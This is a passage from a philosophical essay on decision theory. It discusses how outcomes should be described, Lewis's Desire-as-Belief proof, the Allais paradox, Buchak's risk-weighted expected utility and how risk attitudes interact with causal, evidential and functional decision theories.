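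Properties don't limit splitting by themselves, since "happening on a Tuesday" and "chosen instead of Rome" are both properties. But the same property can turn up in more than one option, which gives us evidence about whether Maurice really cares about it. If he really minds looking like a coward, he should also be reluctant to refuse a dare or leave a haunted house early. If his fear of cowardice appears only when somebody points out that his holidays form a cycle, we have good reason to doubt it. This makes Dreier's test much harder to cheat.

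### Describing the problem first

The *Topoi* article answers Broome with its own "relevance claim", that a decision problem comes with the assumption that its description includes everything the agent cares about. When a textbook describes a choice between bets on the colour of a ball, for example, readers assume that the agent cares about the money and not about how pretty the ball is. If she did care about the colour, the description would be incomplete.

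Maurice can't assume that both of his descriptions include everything he cares about. If "home, Rome, mountaineering" leaves out nothing he cares about, then his preferences are intransitive and he is irrational. If it leaves out cowardice, then the description with two kinds of home is the right one and he is consistent. Decision theory determines whether he is rational under each description, but not which description is correct. The article proposes a separate theory of representation to determine that. On this account, Broome expected the Humean view to answer a question outside its scope, since the view concerns only what rationality requires once a description is in place.

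The article applies the same idea to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. Most people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one in three chance of saving everybody. But when the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. Theorists usually call these answers inconsistent because the number of deaths is the same under both descriptions, but they are inconsistent only if people care about nothing except how many live and die. That assumption about people doesn't follow from the axioms.

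One might hope to avoid the problem by using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which it doesn't matter how finely we divide an outcome. If C is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward, Jeffrey's evidential formula gives

V(home) = P(C | home) × V(home & C) + P(not C | home) × V(home & not C)

In the table, staying at home is worth 0 if it looks cowardly and 3 if it doesn't. If Maurice doesn't yet know what his alternative will be, and thinks that staying at home is as likely as not to look cowardly, home is worth 1.5. He then ranks Rome first at 2, home second and mountaineering last at 1, without any cycle. Once he knows the alternative, the probability of C becomes 0 or 1, and the value of home becomes 3 or 0. So Jeffrey's theory can explain all three of Maurice's choices, but only because the theorist has decided to include C among the things Maurice cares about.

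The article is right that describing a problem and solving it are different tasks. But separating them doesn't answer Broome, because he can ask whether there are rational limits on how people may describe their options. The article leaves this open and grants that an argument against Humeans might succeed there. Humeans therefore need Dreier's answer, which is that a description is correct if it includes what the person in fact cares about. This limit comes from the facts about her, not from a standard of what she ought to want.

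### What did the two-boxer want?

The success claim depends on such facts more heavily than the independence claim does. Consider a two-boxer who finds the closed box empty and goes home with a thousand dollars. One-boxers say that she did badly by her own standards. But if she may describe the outcomes however she likes, she can say that she wanted to leave nothing behind, and assign utility 1 to taking everything in the room and 0 to leaving something. Two-boxing then gives her the highest possible utility whatever the predictor did. Its expected utility is higher even on the evidential calculation, by 1 to 0, however accurate the predictor is.

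Others can do the same. A player who tosses a coin can give a utility of 1 to whatever the coin selects, and a player who walks out without touching either box can say that he got what he wanted. If nothing restricts how outcomes are described, every procedure fulfils its user's desires perfectly, so we can't choose between procedures by asking which fulfils them best.

Limiting the descriptions as Broome does would restore the comparison. We could hold that it is not rational to mind, for its own sake, leaving a thousand dollars in a box. But decision theory would then no longer apply to every possible desire, so anyone who argues for one-boxing from both the independence claim and the success claim would have to give up independence to keep the success claim.

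Dreier's approach lets her keep both. Suppose the two-boxer wants money but also minds leaving any behind, as much as she would mind losing *m* dollars. With a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxing is worth $900,000 − *m* on the evidential calculation and two-boxing is worth $101,000, so two-boxing comes out better only if *m* is more than $799,000. We can check whether she minds that much by asking her and by looking at what else she does. If she minded leaving a thousand dollars on a train this much, she would pay up to $800,000 to get it back.

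Hardly anybody is like that, and two-boxers don't defend their choice by saying they hate to leave money behind. So the usual description of Newcomb's problem, which lists only sums of money, is fair to them, and they end up poorer by a measure they accept. But a theorist can use this measure only if she defines what people want without referring to which boxes they take, as Morris and Ripstein require of any theory meant to give advice.

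## The agent who desires whatever she believes to be good

Some people would say they want whatever is good. The independence claim should cover them just as it covers people who want money. But in *Desire as Belief* (1988), Lewis argued that decision theory rules out the simplest version of such a person.

Lewis begins with a case that opponents of the Humean view might use. Your department must hire either Neiss, an affable and fair-minded old friend, or Meane, who is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, if Meane got the job. Opponents might say that this belief moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that you also desired to hire the best candidate. That desire was cold, without the enthusiasm you feel for Neiss, but "Nobody ever said that only the warm desires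 can move us."

An anti-Humean can answer that this cold desire is just your belief that hiring Meane would be good, or that in a rational person the two always go together. Lewis turned this answer into a formula to test it.

### The thesis

Let A be any proposition, such as that Meane gets the job, and let A° be the proposition that A is good. *Desire as Belief* is the thesis that a rational agent wants A exactly as much as she believes that A is good:

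V(A) = P(A°)

Here V(A) is how much she wants A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(A°) is her probability that A is good. If she is 70 per cent sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, she wants it to degree 0.7. For simplicity, the formula treats everything as either good or not good, but Lewis gave a similar proof for degrees of goodness.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain that Hume rejected necessary connections between distinct things, including states of mind. On his view, no belief by itself commits a rational person to a desire. Desire as Belief makes such a connection. If rationality required this connection, we could call Parfit's man irrational for not minding agony on a future Tuesday, provided he believed the agony would be bad. The independence claim would then be false, because the theory would rule out as irrational any desires that fail to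 match beliefs about what is good.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), deny that the thesis is anti-Humean. They quote the Humean Michael Smith, who allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs, as long as the two are separate states and people can have one without the other. This view may be right about what moves people to act, but it doesn't help the independence claim, because a desire that didn't match a belief would still be irrational.

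### Lewis's proof

Lewis measured desire with Jeffrey's evidential formula, so V(A) is an average of the utilities of the ways A could be true. He also assumed that a rational agent learns by *conditionalising*, which means that after she learns E, her probability for any X becomes her old P(X | E). Her utilities for complete outcomes stay the same.

The simplest version of the proof comes from *Desire as Belief II* (1996).

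1. Suppose that V(A) = P(A°) for every rational agent, whatever she has learned.
2. Learning A does not change V(A). The average already covers only cases in which A is true, so ruling out the other cases makes no difference to it. This premise is called *Invariance*.
3. After she learns A, her probability that A is good is P(A° | A). By the first step, this must equal V(A).
4. So P(A° | A) = P(A°). In other words, A and A° are probabilistically independent, and learning that A is true never tells her anything about whether A is good.
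5. But an agent for whom A and A° are independent can learn something that makes them dependent. She then violates the thesis, although she has done nothing irrational.

For example, suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her town will build a bridge and a 50% chance that a bridge would be good, and she regards the two questions as unrelated. A well-informed friend then tells her that at least one of these propositions is true.

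| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| The town builds a bridge, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town builds a bridge, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No bridge, but one would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No bridge, and one would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her probability that a bridge would be good rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but her probability that it would be good *given that the town builds it* stays at 1/2. According to the thesis, she should now want the bridge to degree 2/3. If she then learns that the town will build it, she should want it only to degree 1/2, which contradicts Invariance.

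The problem arises before she learns about the building plans. Her friend's news rules out only a case in which there is no bridge, so it doesn't affect what she should expect if there is one. By Jeffrey's formula, she should still want the bridge to degree 1/2. She has become more confident that a bridge would be good only because she has learned that, if the town *doesn't* build one, it will have missed something good.

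News of this kind is rare, but ordinary information can have the same effect. Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, summarizes the fourth step as the claim that nothing could be evidence for its own goodness. That claim is plainly false. If John goes to parties only when he is in a good mood, and his good moods make parties a success, then his arrival is evidence that it is good that he came.

Piller also discusses an example by the philosopher Huw Price, whose narrator loves only money and will inherit whatever his Aunt Agatha leaves. If she dies next year, he will get a fortune unless there is a recession. To use simple figures, suppose he thinks that a recession has a probability of 1/2 and would not affect her chance of dying. His probability that her death would be good is then 1/2, and he wants it to degree 1/2, as the thesis requires. Then he learns that Agatha would hate to die in a falling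 market and will try to hang on through any recession, so that she is three times as likely to die if there isn't one. The probability of a recession is still 1/2, so his probability that her death would be good is also still 1/2. But if she dies, there is now a three in four chance that he gets a fortune, so he wants her death to degree 3/4. Learning about his aunt's character has changed his desire but not his belief, so the two no longer match.

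### Does causal decision theory escape?

Hájek and Pettit explain that Lewis, a two-boxer, used CDT to work out which act to choose, but thought that EDT's formula correctly measured how desirable a state of affairs is. Williams's *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010) gives an example that supports Lewis. Suppose you wake up the day after playing Newcomb's game and can't remember what you chose. If you care only about money, you will probably hope that you took one box.

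Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that an anti-Humean can escape the proof by adopting a version of CDT. Williams reports that they object to separating what an agent wants from what she should choose. It does seem odd that taking both boxes could be rational for an agent who, all things considered, wants to take only one and is able to.

Bradley and Stefánsson use Newcomb's problem to show that Invariance fails if we measure desire causally. Suppose an agent thinks the closed box has a 50 per cent chance of containing the million, and that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $501,000 to her. If she then learns that she will take both, she concludes that the closed box is probably empty, and taking both is worth only $101,000 to her.

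The bridge example also comes out differently. Suppose that "a bridge would be good" means that *if the town built one, the outcome would be good*, and that good outcomes have a utility of 1 and others 0. By Gibbard and Harper's causal formula, the value of building the bridge is the probability that building it would lead to a good outcome, which is the probability that a bridge would be good. This probability is 1/2 before the friend's news and 2/3 afterwards, so the woman's desire matches her belief both times, and will continue to match it whatever else she learns.

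Williams accepts that this version of CDT escapes the proof but denies that it offers anti-Humeans an easy way out. Causal decision theorists have several formulas, and he argues that two of the others face the same problem. In one, the agent divides her probability among hypotheses about how outcomes depend on acts, then works out the value of each act under each hypothesis. If she is certain that one hypothesis is true, this formula gives the same values as EDT's, so Lewis's proof applies to her. Williams makes a similar argument about a formula that uses objective chances. (His argument requires the agent to be unsure whether A is good even though she knows how outcomes depend on acts, perhaps because the outcome is partly a matter of chance. If the hypothesis settled the question, there would be no uncertainty for the proof to work on.)

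He also thinks the version of CDT that escapes is a bad guide to action. Suppose the devil offers you a game. If you refuse, you get one sweet. If you play, he flips a fair coin a billion times. You go to hell if it lands heads every time, and get two sweets otherwise. On some theories of what "would" means, it is simply true that if you played, the coin wouldn't land heads every time. Anyone who accepts such a theory and follows this version of CDT gives hell no weight and plays for the extra sweet.

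A causal decision theorist can reply that these theories of "would" are mistaken, and that she should be almost but not quite certain that the coin wouldn't land heads every time. Williams answers that if her probabilities about what would happen always match the chances, the impossibility proof applies again. So to keep Desire as Belief, she must let her probabilities differ from the chances somewhere and defend the resulting choices. This is a real drawback, though perhaps not as serious as the devil's game makes it seem.

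Byrne and Hájek suggest two other ways to avoid the proof's conclusion. One is that the proof applies only to extremely idealised agents, and the other is that decision theory cannot express what anti-Humeans believe. The first doesn't help much here, because the independence claim is about ideally rational agents. The second would mean that the proof shows nothing about anti-Humeans.

### Rejecting the premise about learning

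Even those who keep EDT can question Invariance. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, list three claims that can't all be true:

- How much one desires something is always given by one's belief that it is desirable.
- Learning that something is true never changes how much one desires it.
- Whether something is true is sometimes correlated with whether it is desirable.

Humeans reject the first. Bradley and List show that one can instead reject the third by separating facts about how the world is from facts about what is good and treating the two as independent. The thesis then applies only to propositions about how the world is, and it still holds after the agent learns more facts of that kind. The friend's news about the bridge mixes the two kinds of fact, so this result does not cover it.

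Williams also thinks the proof's most doubtful assumption is that a rational agent could learn any proposition. But Agatha's nephew learned only an ordinary fact about his aunt. Whether her death would be good for him depends on the economy, so we can't treat its goodness as independent of the facts. Bradley and List accept that such correlations exist, and think we shouldn't expect Invariance to hold where they do. If John's arrival is a sign that the party will go well, we can expect to value his coming more highly once he has arrived.

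Jeffrey's formula, however, already includes John's good mood in the value of his arrival, so learning that he has arrived doesn't raise that value. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore offer a different reason for rejecting Invariance. Jeffrey measured desires from a neutral point, which is the value of a proposition that is certain to be true. Suppose a job is worth 20 units more to an applicant than not getting it. If her chances are even, an offer is worth +10 to her and a rejection −10. If she is 90 per cent sure of an offer, it is worth only +2 and a rejection −18. Once she is certain of the offer, it is worth nothing, because it is no longer news. So learning A does change V(A), and the second step of the proof is false.

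The arithmetic is correct, but the job is always worth 20 units more to her than not having it, so she doesn't care about it any less. If her belief that the job is good must match the measured value, that belief has to change as well. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this and suggest that propositions about how good things are change their content as the agent learns, while her ranking of complete outcomes stays the same. That makes the equation consistent, but it doesn't describe the person we began with, because someone who is certain that a shipment of vaccine will arrive doesn't become any less sure that its arrival is good.

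Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities so specific that they include the truth about what is good. He thought we can value one of these without consulting our own opinions about goodness. If we imagine that pain is the only good thing and that everybody is about to be in agony for ever, we have to say that this would be good, even though we give the possibility almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such possibilities would have to include claims about their own goodness, and that anti-Humeans needn't accept that any such claims exist.

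They still reject the simple thesis, but for another reason. Suppose you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. You are 95 per cent sure that it would be good if Ann were saved, and equally sure about Bob. You also want both of them to be saved about twice as much as you want either one saved. According to the thesis, your probability that it would be good if both were saved should then be about 1.9, but no probability can be greater than 1. To avoid this, you could be at most 50 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann. If six friends fell overboard, the limit would be one in six. This objection doesn't depend on Invariance, so it also counts against the causal version of the thesis. The problem is that the thesis bases desire on how *sure* we are that something is good, without taking into account how good it is.

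### Good by whose standards?

Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but point out that it assumes "A is good" expresses the same proposition throughout. If the proposition it expresses depends on the agent's state of mind, then that proposition can change when she learns something, and her desire can continue to match her belief. Some theories of ethics imply this kind of dependence. For example, if "the bridge is good" means "I approve of the bridge", then it means something different when another person says it, and its truth may depend on what the speaker has learned.

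Lewis had considered this move and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new proposition for each state of mind, we can nearly always find one whose probability happens to equal the strength of the desire, but we would have no reason to say it means that A is good. Hájek and Pettit reply that the move can be easy and still succeed, and that the theories of ethics they describe don't choose the proposition arbitrarily. They also consider the familiar objection that people can't really disagree about what is good if they are only reporting their own attitudes. They answer that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that somebody has made a mistake.

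Piller gives a reason to think that some reply of this kind must work. A Humean might think carefully, conclude that an act best serves her desires, and therefore want to do it. Her belief about what is best then commits her to a desire. If the proof ruled this out, nobody could deliberately follow any theory of rational choice, including Lewis's own.

Piller's explanation is that such beliefs are about expected goodness, which changes with the agent's information. Agatha's nephew was certain that the expected goodness of her death was 3/4. If he then learns that there will be a recession, he becomes certain that it is 0. This is consistent with the fact that conditionalising can never overturn a certainty, because he still holds his old belief, which was about the expected goodness of her death given the information he had then. His new belief is about a different quantity, the expected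 goodness of her death given the information he has now.

This seems right for beliefs about what is best given one's own desires and information. It doesn't help an anti-Humean who thinks some things are good whatever anybody believes or wants, because on that view the content of "the bridge is good" stays the same as people learn more. Hájek and Pettit suggest that Hume, too, was concerned with beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on our desires, and that Lewis's results support him there.

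Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues instead that the proof is unsound even if we grant Invariance. Let H be the proposition that something good is the case. H is trivially good, so according to Desire as Belief, a rational agent wants H to degree 1 and its negation to degree 0. From this and Lewis's rule for averaging values, Campbell derives that P(A°) must always equal P(H | A). The agent's probability that a bridge would be good is then her probability of a good outcome given that there is a bridge. On this reading, the friend's news can't raise that probability to 2/3, and my table wrongly treats the bridge's goodness as a separate fact that could hold whether or not the town builds one.

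But Lewis had argued in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no proposition has a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. If he was right, and Desire as Belief implies that "A is good" is such a proposition, then the thesis is still impossible. Campbell notes that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that the 1976 result is controversial. Even so, the thesis now depends on that result being wrong.

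### What the proof rules out

There is a consistent way to want whatever is good. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept that a rational person wants things in proportion to their *expected* goodness:

V(A) = Σ g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

Broome's formula is Jeffrey's with the utility of each complete outcome set equal to its goodness. On this formula, the woman wants the bridge to degree 1/2 both before and after her friend's news. Agatha's nephew, who counts only his own money as good, wants his aunt's death to degree 3/4 once he knows about her determination. Price had proposed a similar rule, that V(A) should equal the probability that A is good *given* A. Broome's formula also handles the case of Ann and Bob, because saving both can be twice as good as saving one.

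So someone who wants the world to go as well as possible is an ordinary agent with consistent utilities, and the proof is no threat to her. She only has to give up wanting each *particular* thing exactly as much as she believes that thing to be good. (Nissan-Rozen, in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, proves that even Broome's thesis can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so it may not be entirely safe either.)

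The proof therefore limits how desires may be tied to beliefs, but it doesn't restrict the utilities that an agent may give to complete outcomes. The woman satisfied Desire as Belief perfectly before the friend's news, but some of the things she could learn would make her violate it. This is compatible with the independence claim, which doesn't imply that every general rule about desires is consistent.

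The proof also does not show that Humeans are right. Campbell explains that Lewis distinguished Desire as Belief from a stronger view, *Desire by Necessity*, on which every rational agent wants the same objective good. Lewis called this view "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and did not try to refute it. Decision theory seems consistent with both that view and Hume's, as we should expect if the independence claim is true.

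EDT and CDT also differ less than they first appear to. After the friend's news, the woman wants the bridge to degree 1/2 if we measure her desire by EDT and 2/3 if we use Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT. Her beliefs and her utilities for complete outcomes are the same in both cases, so the theories disagree only about how much she should want something as a means. Suppose that she decides whether to build, and that leaving the site empty has a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome. She should then leave it empty under EDT but build under CDT. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which a friend who knows what she will do replaces the predictor.

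Neither value can test the success claim, because using V(A) assumes EDT and using the causal value assumes CDT. A fair test has to use how much the agent wants each complete outcome, which doesn't depend on either theory.

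## The Allais gambles and attitudes to risk

Someone who knows how much she wants each complete outcome still needs a rule for combining those wants with probabilities. In expected utility theory, the rule is to take the probability-weighted average. Decision theory is independent of what she wants only if we can separate her wants, which are up to her, from the rule, which belongs to the theory. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of gambles that make it hard to say where the wants end and the rule begins.

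### Two pairs of gambles

Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets. Someone will draw one at random, and the gambles pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

People choose between A and B, and separately between C and D. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most prefer A to B and D to C. Both preferences seem sensible. A guarantees a million, while B carries a small risk of getting nothing. With either C or D, people will probably get nothing, so they may as well choose D for its larger prize.

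But no utilities for the money fit both preferences. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

- Preferring A to B requires u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0), which simplifies to 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0).
- Preferring D to C requires 0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0), which simplifies to 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1).

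These contradict each other, however much the player cares about money. In the table, A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. If we cover that column, the two choices are identical. Under Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, the player should ignore the column, so if she prefers A to B, she should prefer C to D.

Expected utility theory can explain some caution, because an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has a lot. The encyclopedia argues that people are cautious for other reasons too. For example, one coffee drinker can't tolerate more than one cup, while another enjoys the second cup as much as the first but would risk having none only for a chance at much more coffee. Both prefer one cup to an even chance of two or none, and expected utility theory has to represent both as caring less about the second cup than the first.

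Expected utility theory also has trouble explaining caution about small sums. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 however rich she was, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak wants to describe the second coffee drinker correctly. In her book *Risk and Rationality*, she argues that rational agents may care about features of a whole gamble, such as its worst possible outcome, when they choose means to their ends. Her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU), ranks a gamble's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and values the gamble at

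REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), for i from 2 to n

Here pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The agent starts from the worst outcome, since she is sure to do at least that well, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r*(pᵢ). The function *r* is her attitude to risk. It never decreases as the probability rises, and *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

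Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that r(p) = p².

- A is worth 1.
- B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.
- C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

So she chooses A and D, as most people do. Someone with the same utilities who ranked gambles by expected utility would value A, B, C and D at 1, 1.09, 0.11 and 0.20, and would choose B and D.

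Squaring makes the last percentage point before certainty especially valuable. Raising the chance of a million from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.0021. Under this weighting, a gamble is worth what the agent would get on average if she played it twice and kept the worse result.

### Three views of the cautious agent

Philosophers disagree about how to explain the choice of A and D, and each explanation draws the line between desire and decision theory differently.

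| Explanation | What she wants | How she should combine wants and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| She fears regret | Money, and not to regret her choice | By averaging |
| She is cautious | Money | By her own weighting |
| She has made a mistake | Money | By averaging, which she fails to do |

On the regret explanation, getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than merely getting nothing. B then has an outcome that D doesn't have, and the contradiction disappears. But the regret may have to be enormous. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, B has an expected utility of 1.09 before we count regret. A 1 per cent chance of regret brings this below 1 only if the regret lowers her utility by more than 9 units, which is more than nine times the utility of a million dollars. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, a regret of just over 1 unit is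 enough.

We can test this by supposing that the organisers will make her forget the game and quietly pay her winnings into her bank account. If regret was her only reason to avoid B, she should now take it. But many cautious people would presumably still want the certain million.

A defender of averaging can attribute a different desire to them. The encyclopedia describes proposals by Bradley and Stefánsson in which people may care about what they could have had, or about the chances themselves, regardless of how they later feel. This also accounts for the forgetful player. But it makes it easier to explain away any choice, so there must be some limit on redescribing outcomes, as in the example of Maurice's holidays.

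Buchak doesn't change the desires but adds attitude to risk as a third input to the theory, alongside probabilities and utilities. As *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) explains, two people with the same probabilities and utilities can then disagree about what a gamble is worth. This fits the second coffee drinker well, because she wants each cup as much as an ordinary drinker does.

However, Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg doubt that the theory handles the Allais gambles, in one of the two critiques that Buchak answers in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). A life with a million dollars can still go well or badly, so the million isn't a final outcome. Suppose that, whatever the player wins, she also has an even chance of good luck worth 3 units. With the squared weighting, A is then worth 1.75 and B about 1.79, so she takes B, contrary to the common pattern. Weighting by the fifth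 power of the probability restores the pattern in this example. But someone with that weighting values an even chance of a prize at about 3 per cent of the prize, which makes them far more cautious than most people who take A and D.

The remaining view is that taking A and D is a mistake. The HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* reports that Jacob Marschak and Savage replied to Allais that expected utility theory describes what rational people *should* do, and that the gambles are complicated and unfamiliar. Savage admitted that he was first drawn to the common pattern himself, but after laying the gambles out by ticket, he decided that his choice in the second pair was an error. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, likewise suggests that what most people do may have no bearing on what is rational.

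That is fair, but Savage's defenders must still decide how to treat someone who sincerely says that she cares about certainty for its own sake. If they accept this as a desire, she is consistent and has made no mistake. If they reject it, they are ruling out a desire, which is incompatible with the independence claim. They can avoid both results only by insisting that her caution is a faulty way of pursuing her desires rather than a desire itself, and the independence claim gives us no way to determine which it is.

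The choice also affects how we measure ordinary desires. The walker in the umbrella example was indifferent between a dry walk with the umbrella and a gamble with a 13/15 chance of the best outcome (worth 10) and a 2/15 chance of the worst (worth −5). We concluded that the dry walk was worth 8 to him. But if he weights the gain over the worst outcome by the square of its probability, the same indifference implies that the dry walk is worth −5 + (13/15)² × 15, or about 6.3. We can't infer his desires from his choices between gambles until we have decided how much of his behaviour to attribute to caution.

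### What "fulfils desires best" means

The success claim also needs a rule for risk. Suppose we want to know which procedure will serve a player best in the choice between A and B. A procedure that selects B does better on average, by 1.09 to 1, while one that selects A does better in the worst case, by 1 to 0. If we use the player's own weighting of risk, the answer depends on how cautious she is. Her desires are the same in all three comparisons.

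Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, find it natural to judge a theory of how to pursue our ends by how well it helps us achieve them, but they point out that we would already need a decision theory to make that judgment. This problem is more general than the circularity over whether to judge the hitchhiker by what she now knows, because it arises even without a predictor.

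This kind of risk aversion does little to weaken the argument about Newcomb's problem. Suppose that an agent can choose her procedure before the prediction, wants only money, and weights any possible gain over the worst outcome by the square of its probability. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, a one-boxing procedure is worth 0.99² × $1,000,000 = $980,100 to her, and a two-boxing procedure is worth $1,000 + 0.01² × $1,000,000 = $1,100. If the predictor's accuracy is R, one-boxing is better when R² − (1 − R)² is more than 0.001. That expression equals 2R − 1, so the predictor's accuracy has to be above 0.5005, just as it would if she weighted by the probability itself.

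By the worst-case measure, though, the two-boxing procedure is better unless the predictor is perfect, because a two-boxer always gets at least $1,000 and a one-boxer might get nothing. So if the predictor might be wrong, the premise that the best procedure takes one box is false for someone who cares only about the worst case, even if her procedure has a large effect on the prediction.

Few people would defend such extreme caution, and it can do badly by its own standard. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, describes someone who faces two choices in a row:

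1. She can have 1 unit for certain, or 3 units if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't.
2. She can have 1 unit for certain, or 3 units if it stays dry tomorrow and nothing if it rains.

If she considers only the worst case, she takes the certain unit both times and ends up with 2. If she had gambled both times, she would have ended up with 3 whatever the weather. Pettigrew doesn't think such examples are enough to refute a rule, because the rule might make up for them elsewhere. To decide whether it does, we have to weigh its good results against its bad ones, which is the job of a decision theory.

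Pettigrew and his co-authors therefore propose the weaker test of whether a theory recommends its own use. Suppose an investor may get to choose between a safe share, which pays a million, and a risky one, which pays nothing if a company goes bust and five million otherwise. She thinks the company has a 1 in 11 chance of going bust. With our utilities and the squared weighting, the risky share is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the safe one is worth 1, so she will take the risky share if she gets the choice.

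Now suppose she has to leave instructions with a broker. There is an 11 per cent chance that the choice will come up, and otherwise she gets a million. "Buy the risky share" then gives her a 1 per cent chance of nothing, a 10 per cent chance of five million and an 89 per cent chance of one million, which is gamble B. "Buy the safe share" is gamble A. She prefers A, so she tells the broker to buy the safe share, although she would buy the risky one herself. If an investor instead got nothing when the choice didn't come up, her instructions would amount to choosing between C and D. A cautious investor who preferred D would then tell the broker to buy the risky share, although she would buy the safe one herself.

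Causal decision theorists also recommend adopting a procedure they regard as irrational, when a predictor will respond to it. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that they do so because choosing a procedure then leads the agent to a better decision problem. That explanation doesn't apply to the broker's client, since her instructions don't affect the company or what she will be offered.

Her defenders can say that the odds in the example are contrived. Pettigrew and colleagues have no general proof for other odds, but they tried many combinations of weightings and random choices between two acts. In every one, the agent would prefer a slightly different weighting to their own. Averaging always passes the test, provided that the acts don't affect the probabilities of the states. That is a real advantage, but passing proves little by itself, because a theory that permitted every act would also pass.

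### The reply from repeated choices

The usual argument for averaging is that the agent will face many gambles, and that good and bad luck will even out. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) states the standard view that maximising expected value is the best long-run policy for repeated play. Gallow's Erica used the same argument to defend one-boxing, and Yudkowsky and Soares measure success the same way.

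The argument from repeated play works well for the Allais gambles. Suppose someone assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to winning nothing, one million and five million, and plays B a hundred times. Her total utility will be lower than if she had taken the certain million each time only if the plays that win nothing outnumber those that win five million. This would happen in fewer than one series in a thousand. Even our cautious agent should prefer the whole series of gambles, since her own squared weighting values it at about 107 units, compared with 100 for the certain millions.

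But she can agree and still take A when she will play only once. The argument also assumes that the results add up, but often they multiply. In one such game, a player stakes everything she has on each of a hundred coin tosses. Heads increases her wealth by 50 per cent and tails reduces it by 40 per cent, so she gains 5 per cent per toss on average. If she starts with $1,000, her expected wealth at the end is about $131,500, an average that is high because of a few extremely lucky players. But a head and a tail together leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had, so with fifty of each she finishes with about $5.

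Whether she should play depends on how she weighs a small chance of a fortune against a large chance of ruin. Even when the results are added together, a long series only makes a bad total unlikely, and ignoring the remaining chance still requires a rule for risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that long-run arguments became less popular as fewer theorists thought of utility as a real quantity. If utilities only summarise preferences, it is unclear why anyone should want to accumulate them.

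### How the rule for risk interacts with CDT, EDT and FDT

CDT, EDT and FDT in their usual forms all take averages, but they use different probabilities to do so. An essay posted on LessWrong in July 2026 treats whether to average and which probabilities to use as separate dimensions of a decision theory. It adds a third dimension, how choices made at different times should fit together. One could combine Buchak's weighting with any of the three theories. A causal decision theorist who did so would still take both boxes, however cautious she was, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

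The weighting does change the answer in another of the essay's examples, in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he pays her a prize, but only if he predicted that she would pay on tails. An agent who follows UDT chooses her policy as if the coin had not yet been tossed. If she averages the outcomes, she pays whenever the prize is more than $100, but if she squares the probabilities, she pays only when it is more than $300.

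Caution can also help CDT with the Frustrater, the case with two boxes and an envelope containing $40. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that CDT recommends the risky option in such cases only if we assume that the agent is risk-neutral. Suppose she thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box. Each box is worth $50 on average, but only $25 with the squared weighting, so she takes the envelope. But she may not be able to settle on this choice. Once she is confident that she will take the envelope, she should expect $50 in each box, and only a very cautious agent would refuse that for fear that the predictor was wrong.

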